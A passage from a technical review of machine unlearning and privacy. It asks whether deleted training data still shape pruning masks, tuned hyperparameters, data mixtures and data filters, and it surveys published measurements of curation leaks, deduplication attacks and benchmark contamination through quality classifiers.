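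Even a clear difference between the masks would have to be compared with the difference between two runs on the same data. In *How many winning tickets are there in one DNN?*, Grosse and Backes (2020) trained and pruned a network five times from each of five sets of starting weights, always on the same data but with random factors such as the order of the images left to vary. With half the weights pruned, the masks overlapped by about 50%, which is what chance predicts. This held for small networks and for a ResNet-18. When they fixed part of the randomness, the overlap rose above chance, even between networks trained on different datasets.

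Mask overlap can therefore be low when the data are the same and high when they differ. Overlap seems to depend at least as much on shared randomness as on shared data.

Xiao and colleagues list the same random seed for their runs and describe the training data as the only difference. They don't report repeating a run on the same data with a different seed. Using the same seed also doesn't hold the randomness fixed, because a smaller dataset gets shuffled into different batches. The run on the smaller dataset would therefore go through different weight updates even if the missing images had no effect on what the network learned.

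*One Loop, Two Gains* (2026) compared masks from networks that shared a seed. Networks trained on the same data had identical masks. When the training data differed, the masks diverged sharply, though at 95% sparsity the overlap among kept weights was still about ten times the 2.6% expected by chance. So the data affect the mask when everything else is equal. But chance usually affects the mask too, so a single pair of masks can't show that the mask depends on F. That would take many masks built with F and many built without it, as in the shadow tests on tokenizers.

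### Un-pruning

Xiao and colleagues also propose a repair, which they call *un-pruning*. It tries to approximate the mask that retraining and pruning again would give.

1. Give every pruned weight a nonzero value again, either its original starting value or a new random one.
2. Run any existing unlearning method on the full network.
3. Return a fixed share of positions to the mask, choosing those whose weights are now largest.
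4. Set the weights outside the mask back to zero, and repeat from step 1 for a set number of rounds.
5. Prune the smallest weights until the network is back at its original sparsity.

Step 1 is necessary because most unlearning methods leave zero weights at zero. The weights' original starting values worked better than random ones.

Un-pruning is much faster than starting over. At 60% sparsity, it took between 48 and 1,778 seconds, depending on the unlearning method, compared with 12,217 seconds for retraining and re-pruning. But un-pruning did not bring the model much closer to the re-pruned one. The next table shows the KL divergence between the two models' masked weights. KL divergence measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they are identical.

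| Unlearning method within un-pruning | 40% sparsity | 60% sparsity | 95% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original pruned model) | 19.06 | 19.68 | 21.79 |
| Fisher | 16.47 | 16.85 | 15.09 |
| Certified unlearning | 16.49 | 19.32 | 19.08 |
| SFRon | 19.03 | 19.60 | 21.59 |
| SCRUB | 19.04 | 19.57 | 21.54 |
| Gradient ascent | 19.05 | 19.66 | 21.79 |
| WoodFisher | 19.06 | 19.68 | 21.79 |

At 60% sparsity, the Fisher method closed 14% of the distance and no other method closed more than 2%. WoodFisher's figures match those for doing nothing. A second re-pruned model, built from the same remaining data with another seed, might also be about 19 away from the first, in which case the distance would reflect ordinary variation between runs, not the deleted images.

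A second experiment tried to reconstruct training images from a ResNet-18 with 40% sparsity. The reconstructions were worse after un-pruning. Their distance from real images rose from 5,295 to 5,786 with 20% of the data deleted, and to 5,841 with 40% deleted. This is better evidence that un-pruning removes something, but it doesn't show that the mask was responsible, because un-pruning also changes the weights.

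Xiao and colleagues also planned to use membership inference, but decided it was unreliable. Their tests fitted a classifier to separate training images from test images. One version was close to guessing, and changing the ratio of training to test images by a few percent could move the others' scores almost anywhere between 0 and 1. This is a good reason to distrust those tests, but not tests that use shadow models, such as LiRA.

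*PruneForget* (Tai, Zheng and Yeh, 2026) later compared un-pruning with retraining followed by structured pruning, averaging the differences in accuracy on deleted, remaining and test images. With a random 10% of CIFAR-10 deleted, un-pruning differed from this reference by 1.14 percentage points, while pruning the original model without unlearning differed by only 0.43 points. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the gaps were 4.94 and 0.59 points.

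Their own method came closest, at 0.01 and 0.54 points, but the second figure is hardly better than doing nothing. Accuracy is a weak test here because a network will usually classify a photograph of a cat correctly even if it wasn't trained on that photograph.

PruneForget also uses the deleted data to choose its mask. It computes how strongly each group of weights responds to the deleted images relative to the remaining ones, and prunes the groups with the highest ratios first. This may well remove what the network learned about the deleted images, but the new mask depends on them by design. Someone with the original model could compare it with the pruned one to see which parts were removed, which might reveal something about the deleted data. The mask therefore fails the standard of being rebuilt without the deleted data, even if the model behaves perfectly.

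### Why sparsity can still make unlearning easier

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning*, found that unlearning works better if the model is pruned first. They tried to make a ResNet-18 forget one of CIFAR-10's ten classes by training it further on the other nine. The unpruned network still recognized 77% of the deleted class's training images, while a network with 95% of its weights pruned recognized only 26%. A network retrained from scratch without the class recognizes none. On the sparse network, three other unlearning methods also came closer to matching retraining. Pruning lowered the retrained network's test accuracy from 94.8% to 91.8%.

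Their explanation is that a sparse network has fewer weights that can end up in the wrong place. For one method, gradient ascent on a single deleted example, they bound the distance between the unlearned and the retrained weights:

error = O(η² t ‖m ⊙ (θₜ − θ₀)‖ σ(m))

Here η is the learning rate, t is the number of training steps, and θₜ − θ₀ is the change in the weights during training. The mask m removes the pruned weights from that change, and σ(m) measures how sharply the loss curves along the weights that remain. Pruning more weights can reduce the size of the masked change and σ(m), but cannot increase either.

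The bound is compatible with the worry about masks because it assumes that the unlearned and retrained models share the same mask. It compares the unlearned model with A(R; g(D)), while Xiao and colleagues ask for A(R; g(R)). Pruning can therefore make the remaining weights easier to correct even though the mask still depends on the deleted data.

Jia and colleagues wanted a pruning method that depends as little as possible on the data to be forgotten, so they rejected iterative magnitude pruning, which depends most on the training data. In their experiments it gave no unlearning benefit, and the results got worse as sparsity increased. One-shot pruning and SynFlow, which chooses its mask before training without looking at any data, both did better, and one-shot pruning generally came closer to retraining than SynFlow did. The 58% overlap came from iterative pruning, the method that raises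 the most concern.

A SynFlow mask can't depend on the deleted examples, so it has none of their influence to remove. But a mask's usefulness may come from the training data. *No Free Prune* argues that iterative pruning produces better networks at high sparsity than pruning before training because its masks contain much more information about the training set.

### Masks in language models

Retraining a large language model several times to prune it would cost too much, so developers usually run a small sample of text, the *calibration data*, through the finished model and keep the parts that matter most for its output. A deleted document can therefore affect the mask through the trained weights, the calibration data, or both. *Two For The Price Of One* (2026) recommends 128 passages of 2,048 tokens as a practical amount of calibration data, since doubling it brought only modest gains.

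The effect of calibration data depends on the pruning method. *From LLMs to LRMs* (2026) compared ShortGPT, which removes whole layers, with SliceGPT, which shrinks the matrices inside them. Changing the calibration dataset did not change which layers ShortGPT removed, but it changed SliceGPT's results a great deal. ShortGPT's masks also can't hold much information. For example, a mask that removes 8 of 32 layers holds at most about 23 bits.

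*GRASPrune* (2026), which learns which structures to keep in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2, falls in between. The pruned model's average accuracy on standard tasks ranged from 59.4% to 62.1% across three sources of calibration data. The effect can also vary by task. *Revisiting Large Language Model Pruning using Neuron Semantic Attribution* (2025) found that the choice of calibration data strongly affected how well pruned models judged the sentiment of reviews, but had little effect on how well they recognized paraphrases.

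These studies replaced the whole calibration dataset and mostly measured accuracy, so they don't show whether one document leaves a detectable trace in a mask. But in a calibration set of 128 passages, each passage makes up about 0.8% of the data, far more than any document's share of the pretraining data.

If the document to be removed is in the calibration sample, the developer can replace it and recompute the mask without any training. That won't be enough if the model also learned from the document in pretraining, because the new mask may still depend on the document through the weights.

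## How much can hyperparameter choices carry?

Developers use trial runs to choose hyperparameters such as the learning rate (how far each update moves the weights), the batch size (how much data the model processes before each update) and the number of passes over the data. They compare the runs on held-back data, called the *validation set*, and record the best values in a configuration file and often in a published paper. Developers then reuse these values in later models.

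A choice among 100 settings carries at most log₂ 100 bits, or just under 7. Ten hyperparameters with ten possible values each can together carry at most about 33 bits, roughly the size of four characters of plain text. That is still enough to reveal that someone's record was in the training data, and developers publish hyperparameters more freely than weights.

### When a few records move the best setting

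Papernot and Steinke (2021), in *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy*, built a small example of such a leak. They used a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups of points with a straight line. Training minimizes

‖w‖² + α · max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b))

where w and b define the line, x is a point and y is its group (1 or −1). The second term penalizes points that lie on the wrong side of the line or too close to it, and the hyperparameter α sets the weight of that penalty.

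They generated 40 points and tuned α. Accuracy fell as α rose, so a small α was best. They then added eight outliers, which lay near the positive group but had negative labels, and the best α rose to about 8. Anyone who knew the other 40 points could tell from the tuned α whether the outliers were in the data. But the eight outliers were identical and made up a sixth of the enlarged dataset, so the example is weak evidence of whether α could reveal one ordinary record among millions.

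Suriyakumar and Wilson (2022), in *Algorithms that Approximate Data Removal*, give an example in which a single record is enough. The task is to estimate an average, and the hyperparameter determines whether to use the ordinary average or always answer 0. Leave-one-out cross-validation makes the choice by predicting each record from the others and adding up the squared errors. With ten records, their example works out as follows.

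| Data | Error, ordinary average | Error, always 0 | Resulting estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine records of −0.1 and one of 10 | 113.3 | 100.1 | 0 |
| The same without the 10 | 0 | 0.09 | −0.1 |

If the owner of the 10 asks for deletion, unlearning and complete retraining both return 0 when they keep the old setting. The developer gets −0.1 only by repeating the tuning. In the notation used earlier, A(R; g(D)) is 0 and A(R; g(R)) is −0.1.

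Certified unlearning methods add random noise to hide the small difference that remains between the updated model and a retrained one. For a dataset of n records, that noise shrinks in proportion to 1/n², but the gap in this example is 1/n, so the noise no longer hides it in a large dataset. Suriyakumar and Wilson conclude that the guarantees of the approximate methods published by then fail if cross-validation chose the setting. The proof needs an extreme record, here 100 times the size of the others, but a guarantee has to cover extreme records too. The image classifier of Bhattacharjee and colleagues avoids the problem by rechecking the choice of setting after each deletion.

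### Tuning with a privacy guarantee

Differential privacy can limit this leak, but making each training run private is not enough. Suppose a run fails with probability p when a certain record is in the data and with probability e^ε · p when it isn't, which ε-differential privacy allows for small p. The best of k runs is a failure only if all k fail, which has probability p^k with the record and e^(kε) · p^k without it. The guarantee has therefore weakened from ε to kε, which gives almost no protection when k is 100.

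Liu and Talwar (2018), in *Private Selection from Private Candidates*, found that the cost stays small if the number of runs is random. Their method, which Papernot and Steinke later generalized, works like this:

1. Draw the number of runs T at random, without looking at the data.
2. For each run, pick one of the candidate settings at random and train a model privately with it.
3. Release only the best model and its setting.

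In Liu and Talwar's version, tuning stops after each run with a fixed probability γ. Let q(s) be the probability that a single run produces result s, and b(s) the probability that a single run produces something better. If no two results tie, adding up over all possible values of T gives the probability that the whole procedure releases s:

P(s) = q(s) · γ / [γ + (1 − γ) · b(s)]²

Adding or removing one record changes q(s) by a factor of at most e^ε. It changes b(s), and therefore the bracket, by at most the same factor, so the squared bracket changes by a factor of at most e^(2ε). The combined factor is at most e^(3ε), so tuning is 3ε-private however many settings the developer considers.

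If the developer knows in advance what score is good enough, tuning can stop at the first model that reaches it. The probability of releasing s is then q(s) divided by the probability that a run reaches the target. The numerator and denominator each change by a factor of at most e^ε, so the guarantee is 2ε.

Papernot and Steinke used a family of distributions for T that changes the exponent 2 in the formula to 1 + η and the guarantee to (2 + η)ε. Liu and Talwar's version has η = 1. Setting η = 0 gives 2ε, and negative values give less than 2ε but make very short searches so likely that the method performs poorly. Even at η = 1, a search that averages ten runs stops after the first one 10% of the time. When they tuned the learning rate of a digit classifier, Papernot and Steinke got the best balance of privacy and accuracy from a Poisson distribution, which keeps T closer to its average.

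Later work has mostly sharpened these bounds. *Privacy Profiles for Private Selection* (Koskela, Redberg and Wang, 2024) tracks how δ varies over the whole range of ε, which lets a developer try considerably more candidates for the same guarantee. *Private Hyperparameter Tuning with Ex-Post Guarantee* (2025) covers candidates with different privacy levels and reaches a bound similar to Papernot and Steinke's when the levels are equal. The bounds can't fall much below 2ε, because Liu and Talwar showed that a factor of two is unavoidable even in simple settings. Chaturvedi, Henzinger and Upadhyay still describe that factor as the best achievable under a reasonable standard of accuracy in *Near-Optimal Generalized Private Testing* (2026).

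These bounds hold for any private training method. The usual method clips each example's influence on an update and adds noise, and its actual leak may be much smaller. Xiang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differentially Private Hyper-parameter Tuning*, measured this leak with simulated attacks. They repeated the whole tuning process many times with and without one record, had the attacker guess whether the record was included, and calculated the smallest ε compatible with the attacker's error rates. The record was artificial, designed to leave an easily recognized trace in training.

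| ε for one run | General bound for tuning | ε found, ordinary conditions | ε found, attacker controls the selection score | ε found, attacker controls the score and no other data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.59 | 0.99–1.41 | 0.91–1.19 | 2.09–2.36 |
| 4 | 6.79 | 1.91–2.13 | 1.74–1.99 | 4.28–4.68 |

Under ordinary conditions, the attacker learned less from the whole tuning process than the guarantee for a single run allows. Only the last column, which describes an unrealistic case, exceeds that guarantee. Still, it proves that developers can't ignore tuning when they state an ε, and Xiang and colleagues say that ignoring it is still common. The measured values are lower limits, so a better attack might find more. However, this attacker saw every intermediate version of the winning model, which provides far more information than the chosen learning rate alone.

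Developers can also avoid repeated private training. *Constant-overhead Differentially Private Hyperparameter Tuning* (Ding, Wu and colleagues, 2022) splits the training data into parts, averages each setting's accuracy over models trained on the separate parts, and adds noise before comparing the averages. One record can affect only one part, so a little noise is enough, and the extra privacy loss doesn't grow with the number of settings. *Towards hyperparameter-free optimization with differential privacy* (2025) sets the learning rate automatically during a single run, so there is no separate tuning to include in the privacy accounting.

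### Tuning on the test set

Hyperparameter choices carry little information about the data, but that can be enough to make a benchmark score misleading. If a developer uses the test set to choose between models, the chosen model's score is too high even if no test question was in the training data.

Suppose 20 models are equally good, each with a true accuracy of 50%, and the test has 1,000 questions. By chance alone, a model's score varies with a standard deviation of

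√(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) ≈ 1.6 percentage points

The highest of 20 independent draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The top-scoring model should therefore score about 53%, 3 points above its true accuracy. Choosing one model out of 20 carries at most 4.3 bits of information.

Trying more models raises the error slowly, to about 4.3 points for 200 models. A larger test lowers it, to about 0.9 points for 20 models and 10,000 questions. Real models also tend to get the same questions right, so their scores differ less by chance. If the scores had a correlation of 0.75, the expected error would fall from about 3 points to about 1.5.

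In this example, the error affects only the reported score. If another developer trains a new model with the winning setting, its expected score on the same test is 50% again, because the earlier run scored higher by luck. The new model would have an advantage only if the setting really suited those particular questions.

Liu and Talwar point out that private selection also helps limit overfitting to the test set. A choice that hardly depends on any one test question can't fit the test's quirks very closely.

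### Leakage measured on 2,047 datasets

*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) measured how much various uses of test data inflate scores on 2,047 datasets. All were tables with two classes to predict, and a typical one had about 1,900 rows and 18 columns. For each dataset, Roth ran a correct procedure and one with a single deliberate mistake, and compared the classifiers' AUC.

| Mistake | Average change in AUC |
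|---|---|
| Fitting a scaler on all the data | 0.000 |
| Other preprocessing on all the data, without using labels | −0.007 to +0.001 |
| Using the test score to decide when to stop training | +0.008 |
| Using the test score to choose an algorithm | +0.013 |
| Replacing categories with their average label, test rows included | +0.021 |
| Reporting the best of ten configurations on the test set | +0.040 |
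| Reporting the best of ten random seeds | +0.045 |
| Duplicating rows, including test rows, in the training data | +0.001 to +0.073 |
| Ignoring time order in data that change over time | +0.023 |

A scaler shifts and stretches each column of numbers to a common range. Fitting it on all the data, which textbooks warn against, makes it depend only slightly on the test rows, because it uses a couple of averages per column that barely change when some rows are left out. These averages contain nothing about the labels. Choosing among configurations uses the labels directly, and it raised the score on 92% of the datasets.

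Part of the +0.040 difference comes from choosing a better model rather than from luck, because Roth's correct procedure picked a configuration at random. To separate the two, Roth treated the effect of random seeds as pure luck. On that assumption, luck accounts for about 90% of the gain at around 2,000 rows but only 10% at 10,000 rows, where trying ten seeds adds 0.005.

The 90% figure is less certain than it looks, because in a second experiment picking the best of ten seeds improved random forests by only 0.016 and did not improve logistic regression. If 0.016 is the better estimate, luck explains less than half of the gain at typical sizes. Roth also leaves open whether any of these figures apply to text or images, so they suggest which mistakes matter most but can't be used to correct a language model's benchmark score.

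### Do inherited settings matter after a deletion?

For the learning rate and batch size of a language model, the amount of data seems to matter much more than its content. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, trained 3,700 language models and fitted formulas for the best values, with N for the number of parameters and D for the number of training tokens:

learning rate = 1.79 · N^−0.713 · D^0.307

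batch size = 0.58 · D^0.571

They report that the formulas held for different mixes of training data. If so, the effect of a deletion follows from its size.

| Share of tokens deleted | Change in best learning rate | Change in best batch size |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.3% | −0.6% |
| 10% | −3% | −6% |
| 50% | −19% | −33% |

Li and colleagues searched over learning rates spaced about 41% apart and batch sizes that doubled at each step. Even deleting half the data would move the best values by less than one step. They also found that performance hardly changes near the optimum, so a slightly outdated setting would work almost as well.

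*Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) finds that the best learning rate rises with the amount of data, D, if the developer changes the batch size along with D. If the batch size stays fixed, the best learning rate falls roughly as D^−0.25, so deleting half the data would raise it by about 19%.

A single deleted document is far too small for its size to affect the choice of hyperparameters. Its content could still affect which of two settings with nearly equal scores is chosen, especially if it was in a small validation set. But those settings work about equally well, and the choice could just as easily have come down to chance. In Roth's study, changing only the random seed reversed which of two algorithms looked better about 10% of the time. An outsider who sees the chosen setting therefore learns almost nothing about one ordinary document. The exceptions are extreme records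 in small datasets, as in the two constructed examples.

After a large deletion, a developer can recalculate the learning rate and batch size from a published formula, which takes much less compute than repeating the original trial runs without the deleted data. The new values then depend on the deleted data only through the number of tokens left.

The stopping point for training needs more care, because developers often record it as a number of steps. If they delete 10% of the data and keep the same number of steps and batch size, the new model trains on each remaining document about 11% more often. Developers can choose a new stopping point using a validation set that excludes the deleted data, so they have little reason to reuse the old one.

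Data-mixture weights, the shares of training text that come from each source, can carry more. A division of 100 percentage points among 20 sources can hold about 72 bits. Each source's weight also depends on what the other sources contain. Suppose a developer trains on 40% books, 30% code and 30% forum posts, then has to delete the forum posts. Scaling up the rest gives 57% books and 43% code. But the original weight for books may have been low because the forum posts already supplied plenty of ordinary prose, and a search without them might give 70% books.

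*Olmix* (2026) studies how developers can update a data mixture when their set of sources changes during a project. They can recompute the whole mixture, or save compute by freezing the ratios among the unaffected sources and recomputing only the rest. Freezing makes sense when a developer adds a source, but after a deletion it preserves ratios that the deleted source helped to determine. If the deleted source was a forum, the new model won't train on its posts, but the forum will still influence how much of the training data comes from each remaining source.

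## Can data filters leak or bring back the material they were meant to control?

The web contains far more text than developers want to train on, so they discard most of it. For its Beam model, the AI company Reflection removed exact duplicates from 245 billion web pages. It then cut the remaining English and technical text from 111 trillion tokens to 9.7 trillion, according to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

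Four common kinds of filter depend on data in different ways.

| Filter | What it does | Data it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Reference-set filter | Scores documents by how similar or useful they are to chosen examples | The chosen examples |
| Quality classifier | Scores documents with a small model trained to tell good text from ordinary text | Its training examples and their labels |
| Deduplication | Removes documents that closely match others | Every other document in the pool |
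| Output filter | Blocks answers that repeat training text | The training text |

### Choosing public data with private examples

A hospital may have a few thousand scans, too few to train a good model and too sensitive to train on directly. It can instead use them as a reference set to pick the most relevant images from a large public collection, then train only on those images. The selection may still leak information about the patients because it depends on their scans.

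Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues (2026), in *Curation Leaks*, showed that this is wrong for two common methods. Let T be a set of n private images and x a public image. The first method scores x by its nearest neighbor in T:

s(x) = max over t in T of cos(φ(x), φ(t))

Here φ turns an image into a list of numbers, and cos measures how similar two such lists are, from −1 to 1. The second method, TRAK, averages over all the private images:

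s(x) = (1/n) Σ Φ(x) · G(t)

G(t) describes how the weights would have to change for the model to do better on private image t, and Φ(x) is based on the same calculation for x. Their product estimates how much training on x would help with t. In both methods, the developer keeps the public images with the highest scores.

In this invented example, the private images are A, B and C, and the developer keeps two of the public images P, Q and R. For simplicity, both methods use the same numbers.

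| Public image | A | B | C | Highest | Highest without A | Average | Average without A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Q | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| R | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Under the nearest-neighbor method, the developer keeps P and Q, but without A it would keep Q and R. Anyone who finds P in the selection can infer that A was in the reference set. With averaging, the developer keeps Q and R either way, so no one can infer anything about A from the selection. The average scores still change a lot, because A is one of only three private images. If there were 1,000, A would contribute only a thousandth of each average.

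### What the scores, the selection and the model reveal

Wahdany and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the public collection, the scoring method and a list of candidate private images, and wants to find out which candidates the developer used. The public collection had 12.8 million images. The private images came from six datasets, including everyday photographs, satellite images and tissue scans.

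If the developer publishes its nearest-neighbor scores, the attacker can tell almost directly what was in the reference set. In the example, P's score of 0.9 is exactly its similarity to A, so A must have been in the set. If P had scored 0.2, A could not have been in the set, because it would have raised the score to at least 0.9. In one comparison, an attack that counts such clues had an AUC of about 0.95, while a version of LiRA with shadow selections reached about 0.6.

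Many private images are not the nearest neighbor of any public image, so removing them would not change the scores, and the scores can't reveal them. This was true of 98% of the tissue scans but only 34% of the images in STL-10, a set of everyday photographs. The medical images were therefore safer on average, though the few scans that did affect the scores were fully exposed.

| What the attacker sees | Nearest neighbor | Averaging |
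|---|---|---|
| Scores | Reveal nearly every private image that affects them | Close to chance for large reference sets, but reveal small ones |
| Selected images only | Still reveal the private images that affect the selection | Close to chance |
| Final model, after planting images | Up to 21.4% of members found at a 1% false-positive rate | Success falls steeply as the reference set grows |

Averaging protects large reference sets much better than small ones. With 1,000 private photographs from CIFAR-10, an attack on the average scores found every member at a false-positive rate of 1%. The attack probably works because each score is a weighted sum of unknowns (whether each candidate was used), and an attacker with enough independent equations can solve for them. This is a problem for hospitals, which are likely to use this method because they have few images.

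An attack on the final model needs more preparation, because the attacker has to add images to the public collection before the developer selects from it. For each private image they want to test, the attacker finds a public image that the developer will probably select only if that private image is in the reference set. The attacker then gives the public image an unrelated caption, such as "ratatouille" for a picture of an airplane. The wrong caption doesn't affect nearest-neighbor selection, which ignores captions. If the final model associates airplanes with ratatouille, the developer probably selected the planted image, which suggests that the private image was in the reference set.

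TRAK tends to reject images with wrong captions, so the attacker has to add "and ratatouille" to a correct caption. Five planted images with wrong captions left a detectable trace even among a million training images, but images with the milder "and ratatouille" captions left a less consistent trace.

The highest success rate, 21.4%, came from a reference set of 100 satellite images. Wahdany and colleagues confirmed separately that planted images leave a trace, then mostly checked only whether the developer's method would have selected them, without training a model for each test. The real success rate would be lower if the trace were sometimes too faint to detect.

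If a patient withdraws a scan, the selected public images still depend on it until the developer repeats the selection. With the nearest-neighbor method, only public images whose nearest neighbor was that scan get a new score, and most tissue scans are not the nearest neighbor of any public image. With averaging, almost every score changes slightly, and a few images near the cutoff may enter or leave the selection. The new model trains only on public images that resemble the scan, so neither method reintroduces the scan.

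### Private curation

Wahdany and colleagues also built differentially private versions of both methods. For the nearest-neighbor method, they added random noise to every similarity before taking the maximum, and for TRAK, they added it to the average over the private images. This table, again for 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, shows the share of members the attack found at a 1% false-positive rate, where guessing would find 1%.

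| Method | No noise | ε = 100 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbor | 98.4% | 5.4% | 1.1% |
| Averaging | 100% | 33.2% | 1.7% |

The noise defeated most of this attack, but an ε of 100 guarantees practically no privacy, since it lets probabilities differ by a factor of up to e^100.

Wahdany and colleagues leave the effect on the quality of the selected data to future work, but their formula for the noise suggests it could be severe. For the nearest-neighbor method, the standard deviation is

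σ = (2/ε) · √(2 log(1.25/δ))

With ε = 10 and δ = 0.00001, the formula gives a noise level of 0.97. The similarities only range from −1 to 1, so the selection would be close to random. The formula also sets the noise for the score of just one public image. A developer scores millions of public images against the same private ones, and each score reveals a little more about the private images, so the stated ε probably doesn't cover the whole selection.

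Another variant avoids both problems by averaging the φ values of the private images, adding noise to that average once, and comparing every public image with the result. The comparisons don't use the private data again, so the privacy guarantee covers all of them. The noise also shrinks as the number of private images grows. At the same ε and δ, the noise in each number is about 0.01 for 100 private images and 0.001 for 1,000. If φ produces 768 numbers, a typical one is about 0.036, so the noise would be substantial with 100 images but minor with 1,000. However, the average φ value of ships and frogs resembles neither, so the method may select the wrong images for a varied task.

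Removing the most exposed private images doesn't stop the nearest-neighbor method from exposing others. Each public image whose nearest neighbor was removed gets a new one, which then becomes exposed.

### When one record decides another's deletion

Deduplication uses no reference set, but whether it keeps a document depends on the other documents in the pool. In Reflection's pipeline, removing near-duplicates cut the English and technical text by 53%, so a lot of text was left out only because the pool contained something similar.

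Debenedetti and colleagues turned this dependence into a membership test. Suppose an attacker wants to know whether a developer has a certain photograph of a cat, and can add images to the data the developer collects. The attacker adds a copy labeled "truck". If the developer deletes all copies of any repeated image, whatever their labels, the mislabeled copy stays in the data only if the original was absent. A model trained on that copy will tend to call the cat a truck, which other models almost never do, so the attacker can tell from the model's answer whether the developer had the original.

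They tested this on CIFAR-10 with 250 target photographs. The rates below are for a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

| Deduplication rule | Images added per target | Members found | Members found by LiRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete every copy | 1 exact copy | 99.6% | 6.2% |
| Keep one of each set of exact copies | 1 exact copy | 45.6% | 6.2% |
| Keep one of each set of near-duplicates | 8 near-duplicates | 96.0% | 6.5% |

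When the developer keeps one of two exact copies, the attacker's image survives half the time even if the original was there, which explains the lower rate in the second row. The filter treats two images as duplicates if their similarity is at least 0.9, so the third attack avoids this problem by using images that count as duplicates of the target but not of each other. Each added image has a similarity of 0.9 to the target but differs from it in a direction unrelated to the others, so any two added images have a similarity of only 0.9² = 0.81. The filter keeps all eight if the target is absent, but removes nearly all of them as duplicates if it is present.

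Some defenses against poisoned data create the same kind of dependence. FoolsGold protects models that several parties train together by reducing the influence of participants whose updates look alike. Debenedetti and colleagues joined such a group using images similar to a target participant's. They could tell with 85% accuracy whether the target was taking part, compared with 67.5% without exploiting the defense.

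This dependence is also why deduplication can void the guarantee of differentially private training. To measure the damage, Debenedetti and colleagues added 256 near-duplicates of one photograph, deduplicated the data, and then trained privately. Two original datasets that differed only in that photograph now differed in 256 images. Their attack's success rate implied these minimum values for the true ε:

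| ε stated for training | ε of the whole process, at least |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 |
| 1.5 | 17 |
| 3 | 22 |

The guarantee for training was correct for the data it covered, but a guarantee for the people in the original data must also include deduplication.

Debenedetti and colleagues still recommend deduplication. Models memorize repeated text far more readily, and a privacy guarantee for one record weakens with every extra copy. Their attacks also require someone to plant data, while ordinary repetition is common on the web.

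Deduplication can also bring back text that someone asked to have deleted. Suppose a developer finds two near-identical copies of a personal story and keeps only the first. If the author asks for that copy to be removed and the developer rebuilds the dataset without it, the new deduplication run will keep the second copy, which is almost the same text. The developer can prevent this by applying the request to all near-duplicates, including those that an earlier run discarded.

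### Filters that block training text

Some developers prevent a model from reciting its training data by blocking any answer that repeats a long enough stretch of it. The filter must keep an index of the training text, and the answers it blocks can reveal what that index contains.

Debenedetti and colleagues found that such filters allow near-perfect membership inference. In a simulation, they recovered secret text that was in the filter's index but that the model had never learned. Using public code, they estimated that the training data for GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, ended in October 2021. Training the model with differential privacy doesn't help, because the filter uses the original text and not just the weights.

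After a deletion, the developer has to decide whether to keep the removed text in the index. Keeping it preserves evidence that the text was in the training data, but removing it leaves nothing to stop the model from reciting the text if unlearning was incomplete. Developers can avoid this choice only if they can show that the model has lost the text.

### Why quality classifiers favor test questions

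Quality filters can also bring test questions into training by selecting text that looks like an exam. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, describe how developers usually build them:

1. Collect a small set of text considered good and a random sample of web pages.
2. Train a classifier to tell the two apart.
3. Score every document in the web collection.
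4. Keep the highest-scoring share, such as the top 5%.

If the two training sets are equally large and the classifier is as accurate as possible, it gives document x the score

s(x) = p_good(x) / (p_good(x) + p_web(x))

where p_good and p_web are the probabilities of such a document in each set. The ranking therefore favors whatever is much more common in the good set than on the web. Suppose solved exam questions make up 10% of the good set and 0.1% of the web, and news articles make up 10% of both. An exam question then scores 0.99 and a news article 0.5, although the good set contains as many of one as of the other.

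For example, DCLM, a public project on selecting training text, has a classifier whose examples of good text combine machine-written instructions and answers with popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. Benchmark items have much the same form, with a short question, a direct answer and often some brief reasoning.

A document's style alone can also change a filter's decision. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia while keeping the information the same. The average score from the widely used FineWeb-Edu classifier, on a scale from 0 to 5, rose from 1.19 to 1.49. Across three classifiers, roughly 5% to 7% of pages went from rejected to accepted after the rewrite. The model may have changed more than the style, so these numbers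 only approximate the effect of style.

### Test questions in a haystack

Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) tested how quality classifiers treat benchmark items in *Gaperon*. They took 15 questions from MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects), 10 from GSM8K (school math problems) and 10 from GPQA (hard science questions). They turned each into a document with the question, the answer and any answer choices. They then mixed these 35 documents with 99,965 ordinary web pages and had four classifiers rank all 100,000.

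The DCLM classifier put all 25 MMLU and GSM8K items in the top 5%. The FineWeb-Edu classifier also ranked benchmark items high. A third classifier, built by the team that ran the test and trained on labels for general qualities such as accuracy, clarity and grammar, did not noticeably favor them.

If a filter keeps a share k of all documents and a share r of the leaked test items, it multiplies the contamination rate (leaked items per document) by r/k. For example, a pool of 10 million documents with 100 leaked items has one per 100,000 documents. If a filter keeps 5% of the documents (k = 0.05) and all the leaked items (r = 1), 500,000 documents remain, with one leaked item per 5,000. If the developer trains on the same number of tokens as before, leaked items will then appear in training about 20 times as often.

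The filter can't select test questions that aren't already in the pool, though. Godey and colleagues also measured how planted items ranked, not how contaminated a finished dataset was, and they used only 25 items. Even if those were a random sample of all leaked items, r could be as low as about 0.89, which would give a factor of about 18. The bigger problem is that they weren't a random sample. Each was a clean document with nothing else in it, while a real leak may be part of a long forum thread or a badly formatted page that scores much lower.

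OLMo-1 and OLMo-2 are two generations of openly documented language models. Godey and colleagues found exact matches for 1% of MMLU questions in OLMo-1's training data and 24% in OLMo-2's, and they designed the experiment to explain this difference. The developers had used the DCLM classifier to filter data for OLMo-2 but not for OLMo-1.

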